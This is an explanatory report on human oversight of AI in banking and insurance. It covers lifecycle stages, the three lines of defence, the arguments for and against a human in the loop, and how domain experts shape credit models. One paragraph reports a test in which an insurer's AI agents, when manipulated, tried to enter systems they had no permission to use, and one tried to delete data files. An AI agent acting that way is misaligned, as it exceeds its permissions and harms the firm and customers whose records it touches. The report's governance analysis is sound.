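# Human oversight of AI in banking and insurance, from design to certification

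## AI systems in banks and insurers, and the people responsible at each stage

Banks and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, read documents and, more recently, carry out routine transactions. A bank may use it to help decide who gets a loan, and an insurer may use it to help set a premium or settle a claim. Human oversight means the arrangements through which people direct, check, correct or stop such a system. These people need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Many people share this work. Data scientists build the models, and credit officers and underwriters use the results when they decide which loans and insurance risks to take on. Validators and auditors check the models, and the board of directors is accountable for the entire process.

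Banks are adopting AI quickly in credit risk, fraud detection and document handling, and more cautiously where it would affect core financial decisions in the front office, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates national financial authorities. Insurers are replacing or supplementing older rule-based systems with AI in claims handling, underwriting and fraud detection.

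The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) describes in detail who should be responsible for what. The association is the worldwide body for actuaries, who estimate the likelihood and cost of future events for insurers and pension funds. It circulated a draft for consultation in July 2025, and the final text is dated November. The framework is educational and non-binding. The association calls actuaries "well suited for governing AI", but it has an interest in that claim because it represents them.

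### Systems that predict, write and act

An AI model is the component that infers an output from an input, and an AI system is the larger machine-based arrangement around it, including data feeds, cut-offs and screens. The International Actuarial Association takes both definitions from the OECD. The distinction matters for responsibility because a lender with an accurate model can still refuse the wrong people if somebody has set the cut-off in the wrong place.

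The oldest systems predict a number. A lender that makes personal loans, for example, uses an applicant's income, debts and repayment history in a model that estimates the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The expected loss is that probability multiplied by the amount outstanding and by the share the lender would fail to recover. For a £10,000 loan with a 4% chance of default and a 60% loss if the borrower defaults, the expected loss is 0.04 × £10,000 × 0.6 = £240. If the true chance is 8%, the expected loss is £480, and an interest rate that looked profitable may not be. The lender approves applicants with a low predicted risk automatically and refuses those with a high one. A credit officer decides the cases in between.

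A language model can summarise a forty-page file or draft a letter to a customer, but it may leave out the one sentence that decides a claim or state something that appears nowhere in the file. A lender can partly check its predictions against whether borrowers later repay or default. No comparable outcome shows whether a summary was accurate, so someone who knows what the file should contain has to check it.

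An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with limited human direction, so a mistake can lead to a payment or a deleted record before anyone has reviewed it. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a news article about the Financial Stability Board's final report of 15 October 2026, describes one of the report's case studies. A large life insurance company found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. Because these attempts occurred during a test, the case provides little evidence of how often they happen in live use.

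Many systems combine all three. A home insurer's claims system, for example, might start with a language model that summarises the claimant's form and the repairer's report. A predictive model then estimates the repair cost and the chance of fraud. Finally, an agent requests missing documents, pays small claims and refuses those that seem to fall outside the policy. Claims handlers deal with the remaining claims and with customers who ring to complain.

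How much these people can check depends partly on the choice of model. With a simple regression or a small decision tree, an analyst can follow the whole calculation and explain it to a customer. With a neural network, the analyst can say which inputs matter most but cannot easily retrace a single result. With a large language model, even identifying the most important inputs is hard. The International Actuarial Association sorts models along these lines but notes that the boundaries are not sharp, since a decision tree with one split is transparent while one with thousands of splits takes effort to explain.

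### The lifecycle in six stages

Firms divide the life of an AI system into different stages, and the Financial Stability Board holds that no standard set fits every use. Six stages are enough for most purposes: the decision to build or buy, development, testing, approval, use with monitoring, and retirement.

**The decision to build or buy.** The firm decides what the system is for, how much of the task to automate, and whether to build or buy it. A firm that buys a system is still responsible for it. In the International Actuarial Association's view, actuaries who use a vendor's model remain accountable for that use and should confirm that the vendor's controls are adequate for the purpose. The association also wants contracts to allow the model to be audited. A lender is better off negotiating audit rights before it signs, since it will have less bargaining power afterwards.

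**Development.** Developers gather data, choose a type of model and train it. The data should be current, suited to the purpose, consistent over time, traceable to a source, complete, and representative of the people the system will affect. Data can fail any of these checks without the problem being visible in the values themselves. For example, if a lender switches from recording a default after ninety days of missed payments to recording it after sixty, the same database column will contain defaults defined in two different ways. A companion paper, the International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025), recommends that developers list every internal and external data source and chart the flow of data from collection to the monitoring of outputs. A credit officer can then correct any mistakes in the chart.

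**Testing.** Developers hold back part of their data to test the model on cases it was not trained on. They often call one portion of this data the "validation" set, which is confusing because in regulation "validation" means an independent assessment of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use. People who did not develop the model should carry out this assessment, though the association allows an exception where the burden of doing so would be out of proportion to the risk.

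Test results need interpretation. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and an insurer's fraud model flags 50 claims, including 15 of the frauds. The model classifies 960 claims correctly, an accuracy of 96%. A model that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate, so testers also report precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 15 of 50, or 30%) and recall (the share of frauds the model catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%). Statistics cannot settle whether it is acceptable to hold up 35 honest claimants to catch 15 dishonest ones, because that requires a judgment about claims.

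**Approval.** Someone with the power to refuse decides whether the system goes live. Firms usually rate each model as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk models face a stricter process. They go through independent validation, and a committee gives final approval once the developers have resolved the validators' objections. Traditional ratings are based on financial impact and complexity. The International Actuarial Association suggests that ratings for AI might also reflect explainability, autonomy and reliance on outside suppliers.

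Some AI tools never enter this process because they do not meet a firm's definition of a "model". The insurer's document summariser may be one of them, since it calculates no price or reserve, yet a bad summary can cause a claim to fail. In such cases, the association advises looking for separate guidelines or consulting the model rules anyway, which relies heavily on the person asking to be conscientious.

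**Use with monitoring.** Staff use the model's outputs while others watch for drift, a change in the data or in the world that makes the model less accurate. The association gives a pandemic as an example of sudden drift. It recommends performance thresholds that trigger alerts when the model crosses them. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid, but never whether the people it refused would have. Its monitoring data therefore cannot show that the model is too strict, and a credit officer's knowledge of refused applicants is one of the few other sources of evidence. A model that needs retraining goes back to development and testing.

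**Retirement.** The firm withdraws the system when it no longer serves its purpose. Records from monitoring then help the next team learn from the system and help the firm deal with risks that outlast it. For example, an insurer's financial reserves may still be based on cost estimates from the old model, and a customer may still dispute a refusal it produced.

### The three lines of defence

Financial firms commonly use three lines of responsibility to separate the people who take risks from those who check them. The first line is the business itself, including the lending or claims department and the data scientists who build its AI systems. The second line, made up of risk management and compliance, independently checks the first line's work and usually includes the validators. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether everyone else follows the firm's policies. The board oversees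 all three lines, and the firm is subject to an external supervisor.

The separation is mostly meant to prevent conflicts of interest. A lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume is a poor judge of whether the default model is too lenient, however well the manager understands it. The International Actuarial Association connects this structure with effective challenge, the critical review of a model by informed people who are independent of its developers and have the standing to get it changed. Model risk management more broadly draws heavily on guidance that the US Federal Reserve issued for banks in 2011, which many insurers have since adapted.

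The lines are less distinct in practice. Small firms may have no formal second line for models, and the association accepts that internal audit may then take over some of that line's work. Auditors then end up examining controls they helped to operate. Actuaries may belong to the development team, the validation team or the committee that gives approval, so an outsider cannot judge an actuary's independence from the job title alone.

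Each stage calls for different decisions, and the decisions call for different knowledge.

| Stage | Person | What the person decides | Knowledge the decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or buy | Board | How much AI risk the firm will accept, and for what purposes | The firm's strategy and finances; enough about AI to question managers |
| Build or buy | Business owner | Whether this task needs an AI system, and whether to make or purchase it | The business process, its costs and the vendor's terms |
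| Development | Data scientist | Which data, type of model and settings to use | Statistics and software |
| Development | Underwriter or credit officer | What counts as a default or a good risk; what each data field means in practice | Lending or underwriting, including its exceptions |
| Development | Actuary | Whether data and assumptions can support prices and reserves | Insurance risk, statistics and professional standards |
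| Testing | Validator | Whether the model is sound and fit for its intended use | Modelling, and enough of the business to know which errors matter |
| Testing | Compliance officer | Whether the intended use obeys the law and the firm's policies | Financial, data protection and discrimination law |
| Approval | Board, or a committee acting for it | Whether the system goes live, and within what limits | The validator's findings and the firm's appetite for risk |
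| Use with monitoring | Underwriter or credit officer | Whether to follow the output in a particular case | The facts of the case and what usually explains them |
| Use with monitoring | Business owner | Whether to retrain, restrict or suspend the system | Performance reports, complaints and changes in the market |
| Use with monitoring | Internal auditor | Whether the controls work as the firm's policies require | Audit methods and the firm's own rules |
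| Use with monitoring | Outside supervisor | Whether the firm meets its legal duties, and what it must change | The law, and practice at comparable firms |
| Retirement | Business owner | When to withdraw the system, and what replaces it | Performance, cost and contracts |
| Retirement | Actuary | Whether prices or reserves still depend on its outputs | How the firm used those outputs over time |

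The business owner, whom the International Actuarial Association calls the model owner, has the most responsibility. This person is accountable for the whole system that contains the model, from inception to withdrawal. Naming one owner is sensible because, as the association notes, it may be unclear who is responsible for a result, and at which stage, when several disciplines and an outside vendor contribute to a system that keeps changing.

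Supervisors are outside the firm but can still guide it before an inspection. *AI in financial services* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gathers examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work, its contacts with industry and schemes such as AI Live Testing, so firms learn what the supervisor thinks of other firms' arrangements.

This describes how firms should divide the work. In Australia, the Actuaries Institute (2026) and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney judged that governance and risk management in financial services had not kept pace with AI adoption. They were launching guidance to close that gap, so they had some interest in concluding that it existed.

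### Domain expertise, technical expertise and authority

Domain expertise is knowledge of the business an AI system serves, such as lending, underwriting or claims. A person with this expertise can explain, without consulting the system, what the inputs mean in that business, what a right answer would look like in a given case, and what harm a wrong answer would do and to whom. Technical expertise is knowledge of how the system turns inputs into outputs and how it tends to fail. Authority is the power, granted by the firm or by law, to change an outcome or the system itself.

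Developers with strong technical expertise can still misunderstand what their data measures. The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework (Consultation Draft)* (2025) describes a health algorithm that led to fewer referrals to specialised care for people of colour than for white patients. Its builders had trained it to predict spending on health care, and the mathematics was sound. But they did not see that spending is lower in communities of colour for reasons other than better health, including poor access to care and distrust of doctors. The same problem can arise in home insurance, where a model that learns the size of a loss from past settlements will underestimate the losses of customers who tended to accept the first offer.

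A doctor or claims handler would not necessarily have caught the mistake. According to the draft, many people believed that spending was a harmless variable to use. They needed to know how spending comes about and for whom it comes about differently, which years in an industry do not guarantee.

A customer of the home insurer rings a claims handler about a refused claim for water damage. The system has classed the damage as slow seepage, which the policy excludes. The handler reads the repairer's report, recognises the description of a burst pipe, which the policy covers, and knows that the refusal is wrong. But the software doesn't let handlers reopen a refused claim, so she can only add a note to the file. She has full domain expertise, since the definition doesn't require that anyone listen to her. She lacks authority, however, so her presence does not amount to human oversight.

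Her manager can reverse any refusal with one click, but he came from another part of the company and has never handled a claim. He reads "gradual seepage" in the system's summary and sees nothing wrong. He has authority but no domain expertise, so he has no good way to choose which refusals to reverse. A course on neural networks would not help him, because he could learn exactly how the model weighs each word of the report and still not know how a burst pipe damages a ceiling.

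This second gap is easier to overlook because the manager appears, on an organisation chart, to provide oversight. It also tends to widen towards the top of a firm, where people have the most authority and the least contact with individual cases. The International Actuarial Association wants boards to receive continuous training on AI and consult subject matter experts, and wants those accountable for a system to understand it well enough to spot its risks. Most of its training programme teaches AI to people without that expertise, such as executives, lawyers and ordinary staff. To pass knowledge from claims staff to data scientists and managers, it relies mainly on workshops and on cross-functional training, in which colleagues experience one another's roles.

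The handler and the manager could provide oversight together, though neither can alone. Her note, including her reasons, would have to reach him while the insurer can still correct the mistake, and he would have to answer it. She would also need an incentive to write it. If the insurer judges her by how many files she closes in a day, the time she spends on the note counts against her, and the burst pipe may stay recorded as seepage.

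## Why regulators want human oversight, and the objections

Regulators and researchers give four main reasons for wanting people to oversee AI systems. People can correct a system's errors, answer for its results, and listen to the customers it affects, and their judgment can give important decisions a legitimacy that software lacks. An arrangement that achieves one of these aims can fail to achieve the others. For instance, an executive who would lose her job over a faulty claims system is accountable for it, even if she knows too little about claims to correct its errors.

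### Error correction

Johann Laux, who leads a research project on human oversight, gave a standard example in a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. A system that looks for cancer in lung scans will sometimes be wrong, so a hospital wants a trained radiologist or oncologist to check its recommendation. For an insurer's claims system, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system makes some harmful mistakes.
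2. People who know claims can recognise some of those mistakes.
3. The insurer gives these people the time and power to correct what they recognise.
4. Their corrections prevent more harm than their own mistakes cause.
5. Therefore, review reduces harm.

There is little doubt that AI systems make mistakes, some of them hard for an outsider to spot. In *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), the IFoA, the UK's professional body for actuaries, warns that AI outputs can be "useful, confident, and wrong at the same time". The summary that recorded a burst pipe as gradual seepage was one such output.

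The claim about the reviewers' own mistakes is easy to leave out and much more open to doubt. Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. A handler reviews them all, corrects 40 of the 100 wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 27 of the 900 right ones, or 3%. Her review leaves the insurer with 13 fewer mistakes. If she overturns 45 of the right decisions instead, or 5%, her review adds five mistakes.

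In general, let *e* be the share of decisions the system gets wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions she spoils. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the system's error rate is 10%, review reduces errors only if the handler is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. At an error rate of 2%, she must be more than 49 times as likely. Reviewing every decision can therefore become harmful as the system improves, even if the handler's skill stays the same.

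For some tasks, constant human intervention probably makes things worse from the start. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan give the example of software that corrects noise and colour in photographs.

A defender of review can reply that some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose each of the handler's 40 corrections restores a valid claim worth £3,000, and each of her 45 mistakes pays out £200 that the policy excludes. She has made five more mistakes than she corrected, but she has restored £120,000 of valid claims at a cost of £9,000. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify checking every output. The insurer should have her review refusals, where the expensive mistakes are, and mostly leave the small payments alone.

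### When the system is more accurate than the specialist

Health insurers employ doctors and nurses to review claims, for example to judge whether a treatment was medically necessary. The case for having them check an AI system looks strongest if they are better at medicine than the system, but that is no longer a safe assumption in diagnosis.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared physicians with a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. In simulated cases, both had to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when they had enough evidence to make a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so in 36% of cases with textbooks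 and online references and 22% without them. It also reports that on more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The system gets about 252 of the 304 complex cases right and 52 wrong. If a doctor replaces every answer with her own and is right 36% of the time, only about 109 diagnoses will be correct. If she intervenes sparingly and makes just 5% of the right answers wrong, or about 13, she still has to correct a quarter of the system's 52 errors to match its accuracy.

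The study does not show whether doctors could do this, because Microsoft compared them with the system and did not ask them to check its work. Checking an answer is a different task from finding one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare tropical infection might rule it out when the system proposes it, because she knows the patient has not left Norfolk in ten years. She might also reject a correct diagnosis because she has never seen the disease. Microsoft plans a further study with patients at a Boston hospital, but researchers will again compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones, so that study may not measure the value of review either.

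The Microsoft study was also limited to individual generalists, and specialists might have done better. But The Decoder describes a study in *Nature* in which another system, MIRA, diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases correctly, against 78.1% for four experienced specialists. The cases came from real hospital records, although a second AI agent played the patient. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) covers a different study of emergency diagnosis, in which an OpenAI model was correct or close to it in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The debate has moved far enough that the trade magazine Medical Economics ran an article titled *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

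None of these experiments involved insurance claims. A claims clinician decides whether the policy covers a treatment rather than diagnosing the patient, and works mostly from a file that someone else compiled for billing. She can phone the treating doctor and learn, for example, that the file describes the wrong knee. The system might reach the same conclusion if it had the same information, so her advantage in such a case is that she can find out more, not that she has better medical judgment.

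A doctor who reviews claims may also notice patterns across many of them that she would miss in any single one. If refusals from one hospital double in the week after it changes its billing codes, an experienced reviewer will suspect the codes before she suspects the patients. An insurer that wants fewer mistakes should therefore send her the claims with thin or contradictory files, along with a random sample to estimate the system's error rate. The case for making her approve every output, on the ground that doctors know better, is much weaker.

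### Accountability

Even a system that outperformed every doctor would make some mistakes, and someone would have to answer for them. Fines, bans and dismissals discourage carelessness only in someone who can foresee them and act differently. An AI system has no salary or licence to lose, and a firm can switch it off, but that will not deter the next system. So a person has to be responsible, and that person needs authority over the system, because it is unfair to punish people for what they could not influence.

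The chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in a 2026 speech on AI agents that "accountability for regulated activities and outcomes must remain clear" (quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, 2026).

A regulator can fine the company, but shareholders pay the fine, perhaps years after the executive who bought the system has left. This is one reason some regulators also hold named senior managers responsible.

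A more serious difficulty is that the blame may fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash and protects the people inside. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux gave the example of two Boeing crashes. People first blamed the pilots, and only later understood that an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the same warning about medicine, where both clinicians and patients may become scapegoats for the failures of an opaque system.

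An insurance company can easily create a crumple zone by accident. Suppose the home insurer asks its claims manager to confirm 400 refusals in an eight-hour day. Even if he skips lunch, he has only 72 seconds for each. When a refusal is wrong, the file shows his name but not that of the executive who set the daily target.

This example is a reason not to hold the nearest person responsible. Responsibility should rest with those who have power over the system, including the power to choose it, set its cut-offs and decide how much work its reviewers get. The accountable executive doesn't need to be able to interpret a repairer's report, but she does need regular, candid information from people who can. Otherwise, she will say after a scandal that she didn't know about the problem, and that may be true.

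### Respect for the person affected

A woman applies for a loan, and the lender's model refuses her because she missed three credit card payments. She missed them while she was in hospital. She does not dispute that people with three missed payments default more often than others. Her complaint is that nobody has considered whether she is like the others. The argument on her behalf has nothing to do with the lender's average accuracy:

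1. Refusing someone a loan or an insurance claim can do serious harm to that person's life.
2. Anyone who faces such a refusal deserves the chance to give reasons against it to someone who can change the result.
3. Only a person can give those reasons a proper hearing.
4. Therefore, a person with the power to change the result must be available to her.

Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies algorithms and fairness, discusses individual justice and dignity among the grounds for human judgment in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture made a similar appeal on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast. He said that when someone applies to a bank for a loan, for example, having somebody there who helped make the decision is central to the "social covenant" between people.

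The weak point in this argument is the assumption that only a person can give a proper hearing. A language model can record the woman's explanation at any hour, ask for her hospital discharge letter and run the assessment again. The human alternative may be a call-centre worker who reads from a script and cannot change anything. If a proper hearing is one in which her reasons can affect the outcome, the software gives her a better hearing than that worker does.

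A defender of human oversight can answer that respect is a relationship between people. On this view, a lending officer who knows what it is to be ill owes the applicant an answer in person, and an identical answer from a program does not meet that obligation. Readers who care only about whether the applicant gets the right result will see no difference. More data on accuracy will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides can agree about every decision the software makes and still disagree about whether the applicant was treated with respect.

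Human oversight may also be unfair to some applicants, because an officer who makes exceptions will probably make more of them for people who explain themselves well. The lender can reduce this risk by recording the reason for each exception and comparing the people who received one with those who were refused, though this comparison leaves out people who were too discouraged to ask.

Whether or not these replies succeed, the argument supports less human review than it first seems to, because it applies only to customers who contest a refusal. Customers who received a loan don't need a hearing about it, and some applicants would rather have a quick answer from a machine. Some laws give customers who contest a refusal a right to human review. These customers need an overseer like the handler who recognised the burst pipe, provided the insurer also lets her reopen the claim.

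### Legitimacy and professional duty

Most customers never contest a decision, but banks and insurers still depend on their confidence. People accept consequential decisions more readily if they believe that someone responsible has exercised judgment. In a speech quoted by Burges Salmon, the Financial Conduct Authority's chief executive likewise predicted that investors would be wary of delegating important decisions to systems they do not understand. Actuaries and doctors also have personal duties that they cannot pass on to software. Supporters of human oversight conclude that consequential decisions should always involve human judgment.

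On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux said that empirical studies find people trust an AI system more if researchers tell them there is a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each output before anyone uses it. He added that this trust is misplaced if the person is bad at catching errors. An insurer could therefore raise public confidence by paying someone to approve outputs, even if that person rarely caught a mistake.

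The appeal to public trust therefore justifies oversight only if the oversight works. Laux described how a firm might hand its overseer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to record that it has instructed her. He would prefer to test whether she acts on the instructions as the firm intended. He conceded that such testing is slow and expensive, which may explain why firms prefer to tick boxes.

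One objection to the appeal to professional duty is that professional bodies help define these duties, and their members' livelihoods depend on the definition. Another is that a duty to serve patients or policyholders might require a professional to defer to the machine, since a doctor who overrides a more accurate system on a hunch does not serve the patient well.

But professional judgment includes deciding when to rely on a tool. The IFoA observes that "mostly right" may be good enough for some financial tasks and dangerous for others. An actuary might let a model set a hundred thousand motor premiums with only occasional checks, yet refuse to approve the reserves it recommends because a court ruling last week made injury claims more expensive. To do this, she needs a qualification from outside the firm and the freedom to withhold approval.

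### Choosing the overseer

In their IAPP article, Dinstein and Kim advise firms to decide what they want from oversight before choosing the overseer, who must know the subject if the aim is accuracy and the law if it is compliance. For a customer service chatbot, they would pick experienced service staff with the authority to step in on matters such as refunds. The home insurer would need different overseers depending on which of the four arguments it followed, and those overseers would need to see different numbers of decisions.

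| Reason for oversight | What the overseer needs | Likely person at the home insurer | Decisions this person must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Knowledge of claims, and information the system lacks | Experienced claims handler | Those where her corrections should prevent more harm than her mistakes cause |
| Accountability | Power to change or stop the system | Executive in charge of claims | None individually, but regular reports on all of them |
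| Respect | Willingness to listen, and power to change the result | Claims handler who can reopen a file | Refusals that customers contest |
| Legitimacy | Professional standing, and freedom to withhold approval | Chief actuary | Enough to vouch for the rest |

None of these people has to approve every output. An insurer may still want someone to approve each of the decisions that could do the most harm, but it would need evidence that the reviewer improves them.

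### Green's case against oversight policies

Green doubts that rules requiring human oversight protect people at all. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can do the overseeing, an assumption nobody had properly examined. He argues that the evidence suggests they cannot. Working conditions are part of the problem. In a later interview, reported in *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), he says that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

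If Green is right, a rule requiring human oversight can be worse than no rule, because it creates a false sense of security and shifts blame towards front-line operators. An agency that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide who receives a benefit may go ahead once a caseworker has the final say. The caseworker then misses the errors, as most people would, and the algorithm does as much damage as it would have without oversight. When something goes wrong, both the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker.

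His argument applies to finance with little change. A software company can tell a lender that its credit model only makes recommendations, and the lender can tell a refused applicant that a credit officer made the decision. If the officer agrees with the model 99 times in 100, the applicant has learnt very little about why she was refused. The model might be excellent, or the officer might have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

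Supporters of oversight can reply that the evidence of failure comes from particular tasks and working conditions, and that better ones might produce better overseers. Experiments on reviewers give this mixed support. Supporters can also question whether oversight rules persuade firms to adopt bad systems. Lenders used credit scores for decades before anyone wrote laws about AI, and would be unlikely to stop if legislators repealed the oversight requirements. This second reply is less convincing for AI agents, because a cautious board might well refuse to approve them without a promise that a person will be watching.

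Green wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval through a democratic process.

Banks and insurers already have something like the first half of Green's proposal in their independent validators, approval committees and outside supervisors. They have no equivalent of the second half, since nobody holds a public vote on a lender's default model and most lenders would regard its details as a trade secret. A supervisor can stand in for the public to some extent, but only if it asks for evidence that credit officers catch mistakes, not just that the lender employs them. Green seems plainly right that a firm relying on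 human review as a safeguard should have to show that the review works.

### Officials' doubts about a human in every loop

In 2026, financial officials began to express their own doubts about keeping a human in the loop, mostly because of AI agents. Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining accountability for the whole process mattered more than having a person check each output, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). That June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers in Portugal that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed. The Bank for International Settlements published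 her speech as *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports these remarks and cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using AI agents.

The industry had been telling the Bank much the same thing. In a February summary of its roundtables on AI, the Bank of England (2026) noted that the rise of agents was challenging the whole concept of a human in the loop. Members of an expert group that advises the Bank thought the practice might come under increasing strain, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Firms have an interest in saying so, since human reviewers cost money.

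Simple arithmetic supports the objection that it is impractical for people to approve every action an AI agent takes. Suppose an insurer's agent handles 500 claims a day and takes 40 actions on each, such as opening a file, requesting a document or sending a payment. At 30 seconds each, approving all 20,000 actions would take about 167 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 21 people. Most of the actions would be trivial, and the reviewers are unlikely to keep reading carefully all day.

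The Bank still involves humans in its own use of AI. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* quotes a description of the Bank's AI as "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human somewhere in the loop. The Bank's positions are consistent, because an economist can read a paragraph drafted by an assistant, but nobody can read 20,000 actions a day.

Shifting the emphasis to overall accountability serves some of the reasons for oversight better than others. It fits the argument about sanctions well, because the executive who answers for the process can also change it. It can also reduce errors if the executive hears from people who understand claims. But it does not by itself help the customer with the burst pipe, who wants someone to read the repairer's report. An executive can accept full responsibility for the claims process without reading that report.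 An insurer that stops approving each action therefore still needs a way for customers to reach a person who can reopen a claim.

The insurer also has to decide beforehand what the agent may do alone. It might let the agent pay claims of up to £500 but never refuse a claim because of seepage without a handler's agreement. To set these limits correctly, the insurer needs, before the developers finish building the system, someone who knows that repairers often confuse seepage with burst pipes in their reports.

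## What domain experts contribute while a system is built

A learning algorithm takes a table of past cases, treats one column as the right answer, and looks for the pattern in the other columns that best reproduces it. If that column records burst pipes as seepage, the model will learn the same mistake. Testing the model on held-back cases won't reveal the mistake, because those cases contain it too. So a domain expert has to help choose the column. The expert can also say which past cases resemble future ones, which inputs will still mean the same thing next year, and when staff should not use the system at all.

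### What counts as a default

A lender has to decide how late a payment must be, and over what period, for a borrower to count as in default. Researchers use different definitions. Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares credit models on five public data sets. One counts borrowers who fall at least 90 days behind within two years, another separates loans that defaulted from loans that borrowers fully repaid, and a third records company bankruptcies.

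The right definition of default depends on what a lender wants to know, so it cannot be determined from the data. Suppose 80 of a lender's 1,000 loans fall 90 days behind, and 30 of those 80 borrowers later repay everything. The default rate is 8% if late loans count as defaults and 5% if only unpaid loans do. A credit officer may know that most of the 30 are seasonal workers who fall behind every winter and catch up in spring, with interest. A model that treats them as defaulters will lead the lender to refuse profitable customers. But if the lender wants to forecast its cash for February, the model should predict lateness.

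### Applicants the lender refused

Lenders never see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure how much this matters because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of the applicants approved at random, 66% went "bad", meaning that they missed payments for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the usual way.

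Labelling every refused applicant as bad would mislabel many people, and it would use the lender's old credit decisions as evidence that those decisions were right. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants, so if the random sample represents all applicants, a rough calculation suggests that between 16% and 27% of those it refused would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues tested the shortcut on the random sample. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that ignored refused applicants had an AUC of 0.798, and labelling them all as bad reduced it to 0.668. The researchers' own method, which infers outcomes for only some refused applicants, reached 0.817. Three of the five researchers worked for Monedo at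 the time, but the random sample makes this a stronger test than most lenders could run.

A credit officer might use experience to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Such estimates are most needed, and hardest to justify, when past refusals depended on facts missing from the data. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that the inferred outcomes then rest entirely on expert judgment and cannot be tested. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of staff who refuse applicants with a county court judgment even though the scorecard would accept them. If the data doesn't record court judgments, the model cannot account for why these applicants were refused.

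The officer can help more reliably by recording the reason for each override, so that developers can add the missing fact as an input. She can also help design a small sample of loans approved at random. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 random loans went bad, which was expensive for the lender and probably hard on the borrowers. She can cap the size of such loans and exclude applicants whom a loan would clearly harm, although the lender then learns nothing about the groups she excludes.

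### Relationships that must hold

Most credit officers would object to a model that rated an applicant as safer because she had missed more payments. Flexible models can do this by accident. If only a few borrowers in the data were four months behind, and most of them happened to repay, the model may rate an applicant who is four months behind as safer than one who is three months behind.

Developers can rule this out with a monotonicity constraint. Let *p*(*a*, *x*) be the predicted chance of default for someone with *a* months of arrears and other characteristics *x*. The constraint is

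*p*(*a* + 1, *x*) ≥ *p*(*a*, *x*)

for every *a* and *x*. The predicted risk can rise or stay level as arrears grow, but it can't fall while everything else stays the same. In a model made of many small decision trees, the software enforces this by rejecting any branch that would break the rule.

Koklev measured how much such constraints reduce AUC. He trained models with and without them on the five data sets, using three common software libraries and the same split between training and test data each time. The average loss of AUC ranged from 0.1% to 2.4% across the data sets. A 2.4% loss would only reduce an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.78. On card data from Taiwan, the constraint removed dips in predicted risk that had appeared as repayment delays grew longer.

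The losses were smallest on the two largest data sets and largest for Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 inputs and had data on only about 10,500 companies. The average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes also grew by 12.9% there. A lender that only ranks applicants might tolerate this, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities should worry.

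Koklev also deliberately reversed every constraint, so that, for instance, a higher income had to mean a higher risk. The AUC then fell by 8.6% on average and by 21.2% on one data set, compared with 0.9% when the same software used constraints in the right direction. An expert's rule therefore reduces performance only slightly if it is right, but can reduce it a lot if it is wrong. Koklev recommends leaving an input unconstrained when the direction is doubtful, as with age, which often has a U-shaped relationship with risk.

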